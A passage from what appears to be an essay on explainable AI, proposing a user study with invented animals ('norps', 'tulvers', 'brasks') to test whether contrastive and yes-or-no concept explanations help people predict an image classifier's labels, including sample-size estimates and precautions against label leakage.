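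A contrastive explanation would be especially prone to this problem. Any reader who sees "Class 0 rather than Class 1, because it has horns and a beard and has no wool" can work out that Class 0 is probably "goat". A high score would then show that the reader had guessed the class names. Human participants can take both shortcuts too, so studies with people need the same precautions. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the classifier's mistakes and always including a method that only leaks the labels.

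Neither paper tested image classifiers. For now, language models seem most useful for finding flaws in an experiment's design before people take part, for instance by checking whether the test questions can be answered without the explanations.

### An experiment that would isolate the claim

The claim about the goat sentence is that contrast helps and that yes-or-no concepts help. An experiment can test these separately by giving four groups the same concepts in sentences of the same length. It should use invented animals, so that nobody can rely on what they already know about goats. It should also include at least three kinds, here called norps, tulvers and brasks, because with only two, every explanation is contrastive.

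| | Binary concepts | Graded concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Contrastive** | "Norp rather than tulver: horns present, beard present, wool absent." | "Norp rather than tulver: horns 8/10, beard 6/10, wool 1/10." |
| **Not contrastive** | "Norp is the label: horns present, beard present, wool absent." | "Norp is the label: horns 8/10, beard 6/10, wool 1/10." |

Every sentence has ten words. The numbers measure how much of each concept the program detected, and the binary sentences apply a cut-off to the same numbers. A fifth group would see only the pictures and labels, because an explanation is useful only if it helps people understand the model better than those alone do.

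The researchers would generate the pictures with a program that can change one feature at a time, as Sixt and colleagues did. They would train a real network on pictures in which the background is also linked to the class, so that it makes systematic mistakes. Before recruiting participants, they would change the cited concepts in each picture and keep only the explanations that correctly describe how the network's output changes in response.

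Participants would first learn to recognise the three animals from ordinary examples, because "wool absent" means little to someone who has never seen a tulver. They would then study 24 pictures with the network's labels and one type of explanation. Finally, they would predict the network's labels for 32 new pictures without explanations. The network should mislabel half of these, so that anyone who just names the correct animal scores 50%.

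The main measure would be the share of the 32 labels that people predict correctly. The second measure should be the time they take to read each explanation, because the claim is also about ease. Ratings and a written statement of the rule are worth collecting, but the result should not depend on either.

If scores vary as much as they did among Baer and colleagues' participants with correct heatmaps, a study would need about 69 people per group, or about 280 across the four main groups, for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point effect of contrast or of binary wording. Testing whether contrast helps more with binary concepts than with graded ones would take about four times as many people, if that difference is also eight points. The question may remain unsettled because studies have used groups of only 12.

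Giving every group the same concepts has a drawback. Lipton argues for contrast largely because it selects the right causes, but here the sentences without a contrast also use concepts selected by contrast. A sixth group could see a non-contrastive sentence with the three concepts that most affect the score for "norp" alone. If this group did worse than the group with the original non-contrastive binary sentence, contrast would be useful for choosing the concepts even if readers gain nothing from the words "rather than tulver".

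The result for binary wording will depend on the test pictures. If every animal has either large horns or none, a yes-or-no sentence loses almost no information. Some of the new pictures should therefore show concepts close to the cut-off, where graded wording is most likely to help, and the researchers should report the scores for those pictures separately.
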